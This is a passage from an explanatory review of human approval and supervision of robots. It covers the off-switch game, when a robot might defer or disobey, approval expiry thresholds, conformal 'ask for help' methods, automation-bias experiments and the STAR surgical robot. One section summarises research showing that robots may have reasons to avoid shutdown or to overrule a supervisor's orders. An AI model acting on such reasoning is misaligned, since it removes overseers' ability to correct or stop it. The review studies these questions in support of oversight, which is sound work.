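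Waiting for approval also takes time. If each approval reduces the payoff by *k*, deferring in the first row yields 6 − 10*ε* − *k*. With *k* = 1, deferring helps only if the person errs less than 30% of the time, and with *k* = 4 even a perfect approver adds nothing.

A fixed error rate is crude, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also modelled a person whose mistakes become rarer as the loss grows, and a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from deferring is then

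*σ*² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |*μ*| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as *U* rises, and a correction is any answer that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and when the person's answers track the plan's value closely. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly certain what to do and the toddler's button presses carry almost no information. A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then do less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

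### How far the off-switch result reaches

Most approval gates in use are fixed rules. A robot like Teller and colleagues' forklift does not calculate whether to wait for its supervisor, so the game mainly helps a designer decide where a gate is worth having. The game matters differently for a robot that optimises its own actions, because that robot's willingness to wait depends on its beliefs, which can be wrong.

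The theorem also covers only a single decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that a robot facing many decisions has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would lose later opportunities to learn and act. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of models in which a robot serves a person's goals without fully knowing them.) *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be uncertain that the person's answer will teach it their actual preferences.

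The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, a notice about Carey's reply to the off-switch game, argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, rather than on the robot having the right probabilities for everything a person might want. Engineers wire an emergency stop around the planner for the same reason, and the reasoning applies equally well to a gate. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the guarantee inside the robot's objectives but ranks them strictly, with deference and access to the off switch in separate terms from the task reward, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. The proof tolerates some error in how well the robot has learned each term.

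The original game also gives the person all the information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and proves that if the person's observations add nothing to the robot's, the robot loses nothing by never deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. A supervisor who sees only what the robot sees may still know something the robot doesn't, such as which pallet the customer ordered.

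The results are less intuitive between the extremes. In one of their examples, a software assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant can tell whether the code is for version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations of code version and system version are equally likely.

| User's system | Old code runs | New code runs |
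|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but cannot tell the user which code it has, the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. A request that leaves out what the machine knows can therefore make asking look worse than it is. However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, makes it optimal for the machine to defer less.

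### When obedience is worse

The off-switch game concerns a yes-or-no decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives orders, possibly mistaken ones, to a robot that can learn from them. An obedient robot carries out each order as given. The alternative robot treats the orders as evidence about what the person wants and does whatever best fits its estimate.

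If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of the person is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average as the first, and strictly better if it would ever depart from an order. It can do better because one mistaken order stands out against many sensible ones. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

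The conclusion reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a supervisor keeps sending a forklift the long way round because the short lane floods after rain. If the planner has no variable for standing water, these orders look like mistakes, and a robot that corrects them will drive into the water. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model can explain them. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

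This argument concerns average value, but an approval gate usually exists to ensure that the supervisor decides and that rejected plans are not executed. Nobody can guarantee either if the robot may overrule a rejection whenever the plan scores well under its model. For irreversible or dangerous actions, the possible gain from disobedience rarely justifies losing these assurances. The case for disobedience is stronger when the order itself is dangerous, as when a supervisor tells a forklift to reverse towards someone.

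### How long an approval lasts

An approval covers one plan in the scene as it was when the person saw it. If the planner changes the plan, the approval no longer applies. If the scene changes, the approval may or may not still apply. If changes that matter happen at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that none has happened *t* minutes after the person saw the scene is e^(−*t*/10). After eight minutes, the approval has about a 45% chance of still applying to the scene.

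A robot can check for itself whether the scene has changed. It stores the measurements on which the person based the approval, compares them with new ones, and asks for approval again if any differs by more than a threshold *δ*. The surgical robot STAR, for instance, uses 3 mm of tissue movement as its threshold for replanning.

The choice of *δ* follows from how much change the plan can tolerate. Suppose an approved route passes a stack of crates with a clearance *m*. The robot's measurement of the stack may be off by *e*. The stack can move at a speed *u*, and a time *τ* can pass between the last successful check and the moment the robot stands still. The approval remains safe if all of these together fit inside the clearance:

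*δ* ≤ *m* − *e* − *uτ*.

If the forklift with automatic braking, which needs 1.5 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second, checks ten times a second, *τ* is 1.6 seconds. With half a metre of clearance, a measurement error of up to 5 centimetres and another machine pushing the stack at 0.1 metres per second, *δ* can be at most 0.5 − 0.05 − (0.1 × 1.6) = 0.29 metres.

The threshold *δ* also has a lower limit, because two measurements of a stack that has not moved can differ by 10 centimetres if each is off by 5 in opposite directions. With a smaller threshold, the forklift would sometimes request approval when the stack had not moved, and a supervisor who gets many pointless requests may stop reading them. So *δ* should lie between 10 and 29 centimetres here, and a designer who wants few interruptions would choose a value near the top of that range.

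For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, *uτ* is 2.4 metres, far more than the clearance. No threshold works, so the forklift needs either an automatic stop for people or a much larger clearance.

A single *δ* also cannot cover every kind of change. A shift in position, a change in weight and a new object in view have no common scale, so each needs its own limit. The robot doesn't measure some changes, such as a spill it cannot see or a customer cancelling the order, so approval also needs a time limit, after which it lapses whatever the sensors show.

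### Letting the robot decide when to ask

A person who checks every plan puts most of their effort into plans that were fine. A robot could ask only when it is unsure, but neural networks are often confident and wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

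Suppose a kitchen robot runs KnowNo, and someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

1. The language model writes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold.
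4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or halts the robot.

The software sets the threshold using example situations for which people have marked the correct answer. Suppose there are 99 examples and the user accepts a failure rate *α* of 15%. The software ranks the examples by the score the model gave the correct answer and uses the 85th highest score as the threshold. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its correct answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of scoring high enough for the robot to keep it. This holds even if the model is bad, but the threshold is then low, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

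Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold to get a guarantee that holds for one fixed set of examples. With 99% probability over the choice of examples, the robot completes at least a share 1 − *α* of new tasks. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences and used the lowest score of any correct step, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

It depends on four assumptions:

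- New situations come from the same distribution as the examples, independently of one another.
- The text that the language model receives describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can physically carry out whichever step it or the person selects.
- The person always answers correctly when asked.

The trials on real robots show how much the third assumption matters. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot ended up with the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to execute a correct plan. It asked for help in 67% of cases. Without any help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time. On a multi-step task of sorting toy food to a simulated person's taste, with a target of 75%, the plan was right in 76% of 50 trials and the task succeeded in 74%. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.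 With a simpler rule that added up the model's own probabilities, it asked at 72% of the steps for the same planning success.

The assumption that the person always answers correctly is easy to relax in theory. If the robot asks the person in a share *q* of tasks and the person answers wrongly at a rate *ε*, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − *α* to 1 − *α* − *qε*. With the kitchen's figures, a person who is wrong one time in ten lowers the guaranteed rate from 85% to about 78%.

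Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all situations. If metal bowls appear in 2% of situations, a robot that microwaves every metal bowl can still meet an 85% success target. The method also counts all failures equally, whether the robot starts a fire or misplaces an apple. KnowNo therefore bounds how often the robot gets its task wrong but does not guarantee safety.

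Later systems remove some of these assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with robots that may be unable to do what the person wants. The robot arm generates ten candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulation, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. A calibrated check then keeps the descriptions that may fit the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot acts, and if several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement by hand and learns from the correction.

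All the correct options are guaranteed to be in the set at least 85% of the time, provided that the descriptions match what the movements would really do. That is a big assumption, because both the simulation and the descriptions come from neural networks. On two tasks with a real arm, people using this method had to intervene in 5% to 6% of the time steps, counting each question as one step. They intervened in 6% to 10% when they watched constantly and took over as they saw fit, and in 16% to 26% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. The calibration tests used only 40 cases per task, so a measured rate of 85% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way.

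Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure failure over the whole task instead of inferring it from the correctness of each choice. Their R2-VLA software estimates at each decision point how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do, and queries the expert if the estimate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run complete tasks with each candidate value and count failures. They keep only thresholds with so few failures that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were above the target, and from these choose the one that results in the fewest queries to the expert.

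This accounts for the helper's mistakes more fully than KnowNo does. Failures caused by the helper's bad advice during calibration are already counted, so the guarantee requires the helper to perform as well in use as in calibration, rather than always be right. In the experiments, however, the helper was another trained network and the robot was simulated, so it is still unclear how a tired person would affect the result.

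R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed the other by about one percentage point (78.9% against 80%). The targets were modest, ranging from 35% to 80%. With one of the three robot models, R2-VLA averaged 72.0% success, compared with 65.5% for a version that asked equally often but at random moments. On the longest tasks, the same model asked at 66% of decision points and still succeeded only 43% of the time.

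Certifying much stricter targets this way would take many more test runs. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of tasks, an engineer needs about 300 test runs without a failure, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Testing several thresholds at once requires more. Liu and colleagues also have to repeat the calibration with fresh runs each time the robot adds expert corrections to its memory. The corrections change how the robot behaves, so the old threshold expires, for much the same reason as an approval does.

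### Machine checks around the person

Automatic checks can supplement a person's approval. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing two automatic gates between a robot's planner and its motors. The proposal is for robots that run on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and vision-language-action models.

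The *decision gate* checks a plan before the robot starts. It uses signals from separate monitors, which may include a second language model that evaluates the plan, a set of written rules or a conformal check like KnowNo's. If the risk is too high, the gate rejects the plan and requests a new one or asks the user. The *action gate* is a runtime monitor that checks each motor command during the movement and slows, alters or blocks any command that would break a physical limit.

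| | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision gate | A hot pan placed on wood, an ambiguous instruction, a step that relies on a drawer being open when it is shut | A push or slip during the movement, and any mistake that it shares with the planner |
| Action gate | Collisions, excessive force, joints moving past their limits | A smooth, gentle movement that throws away something the owner wanted to keep |
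| Person | A plan that follows the instruction but not the intention, and facts that no sensor records | Anything the display leaves out, and whatever changes after the approval |

The gates can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. They propose that the decision gate instead query the action gate to check whether the robot can keep a larger distance, say 1 metre rather than 0.3. If it can, the robot would continue more slowly by another route. The paper argues for this design but reports no experiments in its main text, so there is no measured failure rate to compare with KnowNo's.

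Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a decision gate built on a foundation model may share the planner's training data and make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, in which case the action gate has to limit the robot to cautious movements until the decision gate finishes. Using a simulator as the judge has a similar weakness. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a simulated test of a plan guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes.

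An automatic gate also changes the supervisor's work. Suppose that a decision gate stops 60% of the harmful plans and 5% of the good ones in the first example of this section. The supervisor now sees 20 harmful plans among about 920 instead of 50 among 1,000. If the supervisor still catches 80% of them, the harmful share of approved plans falls from 1.2% to 0.5%. But the catch rate may drop, because the gate has removed the easiest cases and the supervisor knows that it is there. If the catch rate drops to 50%, the harmful share returns to 1.2%, and the gate's only effect is that more good plans are rejected.

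## Experiments on people who supervise robots

The calculations so far assumed that the supervisor catches 80% of harmful plans or presses a button after 1.5 seconds. Experiments can replace these invented figures with measured ones, but the measurements vary widely with the display, the workload and how obvious the error is, and most come from simulations with a few dozen participants.

### Consent compared with exception

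In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, according to Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. A second experiment by Ruff's group did not find this difference.

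Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The first was a plain table and the second a timeline. The third was a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. The fourth used management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves and the person had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

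The four groups scored about the same with 7 events, but with 13 the group that received advice did worst, and the other three were statistically indistinguishable. Cummings and Mitchell treat the advice display as the closest match to management by consent, but the match is poor because the display recommended schedule changes and left the person to carry out every action, whereas a consent gate presents a plan that the person only has to approve. People with this display also kept asking for later deadlines, which added to their work. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a distracting display than against management by consent.

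The most serious errors involved cancelled targets. A text message announced each cancellation, and the person had to make sure no drone attacked that target. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the calmer ones. Under exception, a drone would fire if the person overlooked the message. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, because the exception group made more such errors than the groups with the timeline or the advice. But the differences weren't statistically significant, and the group with the plain table, which had no automation to rely on, also made more errors.

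In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 experienced Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios. In each one, either an air traffic control instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the displays and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

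Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots missed more conflicts when they trusted air traffic control highly, and also when they had little trust in the automation. Making supervisors more suspicious of a robot may therefore not make them better at checking its plans.

Airline pilots preferred consent in the survey described earlier, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it generally reduces errors. The stronger argument for consent is that the robot waits if nobody answers. Letting supervisors choose between consent and veto may not help either. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a drone simulation in which highly extraverted people tended to choose veto and less extraverted people chose consent. The choice seems to depend more on personality than on which arrangement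 suits the task.

### Accepting wrong plans

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a planned display for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. They compared having a recommendation with having none, rather than consent with exception. Sixty-four engineering students used paper mock-ups to choose which missile to send to a new target. In one of each student's two trials, icons showed a ranking of three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not account for a piece of intelligence.

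The students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain therefore dropped the ranking from the next prototype and had the software list only the missiles that could reach the target. This was a cautious response to limited evidence, since each student made only one decision with the ranking.

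Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research on automation bias in 2010. They found that people missed problems the machine did not report and followed its wrong advice. Both experts and novices made these errors, and the researchers concluded that training and instructions did not prevent them. People monitored automation poorly mainly when other tasks competed for their attention.

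*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to check the machine's advice, so these studies may exaggerate how often a trained supervisor would accept a bad plan. However, the Boeing pilots show that expertise is not enough if the display hides what the machine is about to do.

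Letting a person edit a plan can also make the plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six initial plans were flawed.

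Human involvement helped repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but it made the plan worse on some tasks. It also took people more mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions, without making them better at judging when to trust the result. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would leave people fewer errors to repair, but they could still spoil its good plans.

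*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking a coding agent's finished work. The task resembles approving a robot's plan that looks right but contains a hidden mistake, although the study involved no robot. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

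Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors.

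People supervising a moving robot also tend to react to visible trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices watching a robot explore an area stepped in when it stopped or failed to make progress. That is a sensible rule for a stuck robot, but a supervisor following it would miss a forklift driving smoothly towards the wrong pallet.

Reliable automation can make checking worse. In one of the drone simulations Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants with a highly automated route planner missed an error that followed a series of correct routes. In another, highly automated planning made the routing task slower because people spent time verifying a planner they knew to be imperfect. Proper checking may therefore use up the time the automation was meant to save.

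### How quickly people respond

The best data on response times come from experiments in which a partly automated car signals its driver to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else. Takeover times also varied more between drivers when the average was longer.

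Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how quickly 26 drivers in a simulator took over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some may have taken their time, so the upper figure doesn't show how long they would have needed in an emergency.

These times change the stopping distances calculated earlier. With half a second of system delay, a forklift moving at 2 metres per second would travel 7.4 metres if the person took 2.7 seconds to react, and 42 metres if the person took 20 seconds. A designer who allows only for the average reaction time leaves too little stopping distance for slower people.

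A robot supervisor may react faster than these drivers, because pressing a stop button is easier than steering a car back to safety. The supervisor may also be slower, because takeover times are usually measured from a warning, and a supervisor may have to notice an error without one. A driver who takes the wheel quickly may still respond wrongly.

### How many robots one person can supervise

One person can supervise several robots if each works well alone and needs only occasional attention. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich use a curve to show how a robot's effectiveness falls as a person neglects it. A remotely steered robot can be very effective but fails almost as soon as its operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot stays equally effective when neglected, though it may never match the steered robot's best performance. Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect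 to a communication delay, because a supervisor who turns to another robot leaves the first waiting for its next instruction.

The *fan-out* model turns this idea into a number. *Neglect time*, *NT*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time*, *IT*, is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The largest number of robots that one person can serve is

(*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*.

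If a forklift works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is (9 + 1)/1 = 10. If the supervisor also needs a minute to work out what the forklift was doing, each visit takes 2 minutes and the fan-out falls to (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) added such delays to the model for simulated drones. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because people lost track of the situation and were slow to notice that a drone needed them. Even under management by exception, which should reduce the number of requests, predicted capacity fell by 36%. For the forklifts, these reductions would lower a fan-out of 10 to 3.3 or 6.4.

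The simple formula also assumes that the forklifts need help one at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and the supervisor cannot recover the minutes spent idle earlier. The table shows a standard queueing model's predictions if each forklift still averages 9 minutes alone and 1 minute of help, but both times vary randomly.

| Forklifts | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts | Forklifts working at any moment |
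|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

Going from 10 to 15 forklifts increases the number working at once by only about 1.3, because most of the extra ones are waiting. If the forklifts wait for consent, the delays only reduce output. If they instead proceed unless vetoed within 30 seconds, many will act before the supervisor has looked at the plan.

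The model still understates the difficulty of supervision because it assumes that the forklifts run into problems independently. If rain causes problems for all ten at once and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits nine minutes. A single long problem also blocks the queue. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) uses data from the JET fusion facility, where individual problems in remotely operated bolting took between 12 and 635 seconds. If one forklift needed the supervisor for 635 seconds, about six of the other nine would be waiting by the end.

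### Tests of possible remedies

Designers often try to improve approval by explaining the plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) tested explanations of simple robot plans written by a language model. Each explanation indicated whether the plan would work and, if not, which step would fail. People judged the plans more accurately with these explanations, although their trust changed little. But such an explanation is a second opinion on the plan, and if it repeats the planner's mistake, it gives the supervisor another reason to approve it. According to He and colleagues, explanations in earlier research reduced over-reliance in some settings but not consistently, and sometimes made a system seem more competent than it was.

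The evidence for motion previews is stronger. Eric Rosen and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. A headset that drew the movement over the real scene raised accuracy by 16% and cut the time needed by 62%, compared with the next best display. This supports using previews to catch visible collisions, but a preview may not help if the software has missed an obstacle or misinterpreted the task.

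A preview can also correct a wrong assumption about the robot's body. *PerceptTwin* (2026), which plays a plan in a simulated copy of the scene, gives the example of putting a mug in a fridge. Most people could pick up the mug before opening the door, but a one-armed robot has to open the door first, so a written plan with the steps in the wrong order might look fine. The simulation can also display error messages, which should help people but makes it harder to tell how much of any benefit comes from seeing the motion.

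The case for displaying uncertainty is weaker. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the advice display highlighted predicted busy periods without showing that those further in the future were much less certain. Under pressure, people treated all the predictions as equally likely. Showing the uncertainty might have helped, but no group in the experiment saw it. A study of displayed confidence levels, cited by He and colleagues, concluded that better-calibrated trust was not enough to improve joint decisions. A supervisor who knows that a plan is 70% certain still needs a way to find out what might be wrong with it.

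Another way to keep supervisors alert might be to plant errors, as airport X-ray systems do by inserting images of weapons into the pictures of bags. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment indirectly tests this, because some hidden defects came after a failure that everyone could see. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference may be much smaller. If alertness does fade that quickly, planted errors would have to be so frequent that supervisors would spend much of their time on them.

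Feedback may work better. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But participants had also gained practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback, so the effect of feedback is uncertain.

A system could instead try to detect inattention. The same experiment recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Mouse and keyboard activity is no better a sign of care. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A gate that requires regular clicks might therefore encourage the wrong behaviour.

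Ruff and Calhoun describe attempts to adjust the automation to the person. When a participant's performance fell, the software took over more of an image-analysis task. This improved performance compared with a fixed level of automation, and participants preferred it. But in a later experiment with 24 people, changing the level according to performance worked no better than changing it on a timetable, so the benefit may have come from the variety.

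Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, compared three rates at which software prompted people to consider a new plan for a group of simulated vehicles. Rapid replanning increased workload and worsened performance. This supports asking people less often, but it doesn't show that they answer harder questions well.

Fewer but harder questions may not save any time either. If each forklift asks half as often but needs 2 minutes of help instead of 1, the fan-out is (18 + 2)/2, which is still 10. The supervisor is just as busy, and the average wait with ten forklifts doubles to 4 minutes. The change helps only if the number of questions falls faster than the time per question rises, or if the supervisor makes better decisions with fewer interruptions.

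### Rare errors and long shifts

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real work. Four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six coding tasks contained a defect, and half of He and colleagues' plans were flawed. Such frequent errors give participants good reason to keep looking for them. A supervisor whose robot has proposed nothing harmful for a month may have stopped looking, so supervisors could catch a much smaller share of errors in real work than in the laboratory.

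Laboratory participants may also perform worse than real supervisors because they usually know the task less well and nobody gets hurt if they approve a bad plan. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so a laboratory catch rate can't simply be adjusted up or down to estimate the rate in a warehouse.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors while also accepting or rejecting the objects it detected. The realistic equipment made this much closer to real supervision than a paper mock-up is. But the working conditions were still very different from those late in a night shift, because participants worked in separate sessions with short breaks and questionnaires between them.

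Directly testing how people respond to rare harmful plans would take a long time. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, researchers would have to show people about 30,000 plans to observe their reactions to 30 harmful ones. At one plan a minute, that takes 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Comparing two displays, or the first hour of a shift with the last, would take several times as long. Researchers can shorten the experiment by adding more harmful plans, but those plans would then no longer be rare. Companies that run robots accumulate enough hours, but their records may miss harmful plans that a supervisor approved and that happened to hurt nobody.

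## Surgical robots: trials on models, animals and patients

Surgical researchers have added human approval steps to working robots and counted the errors that followed. Most of these trials used plastic models, dead tissue or a few live animals. Meanwhile, hospitals have for years treated patients with robots that carry out clinician-approved plans, often on parts of the body that stay fairly still.

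### Autonomy levels and approval

Surgeons and engineers usually rank surgical robots from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5, at which a robot would operate without a human. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a widely used scale in 2017, and Tamás Haidegger published more detailed definitions in 2019. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) summarises both. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) drew up another version to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared.

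| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects one or approves the robot's choice | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| Haidegger | The robot completes most of a procedure and makes low-level decisions | The robot carries out complete procedures from plans that a person has approved |
| Lee and colleagues | The robot proposes several plans, and the surgeon selects or revises one | The robot selects the best plan itself, and the surgeon approves it |

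A robot that produces one plan for a whole procedure and waits for the surgeon to accept it is at level 3 on Yang's scale and level 4 on the other two. If it instead offers two plans for the surgeon to choose from, it drops to level 3 on Lee's scale. Saeidi and colleagues place the da Vinci, a widely used robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, at level 0, while Lee and colleagues place this kind of remote control at level 1.

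The disagreement could affect how robots are approved. According to Lee and colleagues, some experts expect the FDA to put level 4 robots in its highest risk class, which usually means a longer and more expensive approval process. If the FDA used Lee's definitions, a manufacturer could lower a robot's level by adding a second plan to the screen, even if the surgeon had no use for it.

### How STAR asks for approval

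The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of bowel together, an operation called an *anastomosis*. Stitches that are too shallow or too far apart can let the bowel leak. In the 2022 version, which works through small openings in the abdomen, one robot arm holds a suturing tool and another holds a pair of cameras. Before the robot sews, a surgeon cuts the bowel, suspends the two ends on threads and puts fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue.

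1. The operator requests a plan. A neural network tracks the markers and detects when the tissue stops moving at a pause in breathing.
2. The cameras record the shape of the still tissue, and the software generates two plans with stitches 3 mm apart. One plan has extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are hard to prevent.
3. The software filters noise out of the plans and predicts where the tool would collide with tissue. It discards unusable plans and generates new ones.
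4. The operator chooses one of the two plans.
5. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
6. The cameras take a new picture. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the system notifies the operator to start a new plan, which again needs approval. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one.

Saeidi and colleagues chose 3 mm because a larger shift exceeds half the width of the tool's jaw, so the tool could misplace the stitch. The software compares each new picture with the one from the start of the plan rather than with the previous one. If the tissue creeps by 1 mm per stitch, STAR's rule triggers a new plan after the fourth stitch, whereas a comparison with the previous picture would never trigger one. However, the rule depends entirely on the markers, so it could miss swelling or bleeding that leaves them in place.

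The software times the needle. The tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes half a second to go through, which leaves 0.6 seconds in which to fire it. A person firing it by hand would often be late. Saeidi and colleagues' network judged the tissue's movement correctly in about 90% of samples from live pigs, compared with 92% on models.

The robot cannot measure the force at the tip of its tool or detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw. The operator has to watch a two-dimensional camera image for stitches that catch only one layer. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor to detect missed layers, so the operator would no longer have to check for them.

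### What happened on models and in pigs

| | Plastic models | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by STAR | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Right first time | 83% | 66% |
| Average size of a correction | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |
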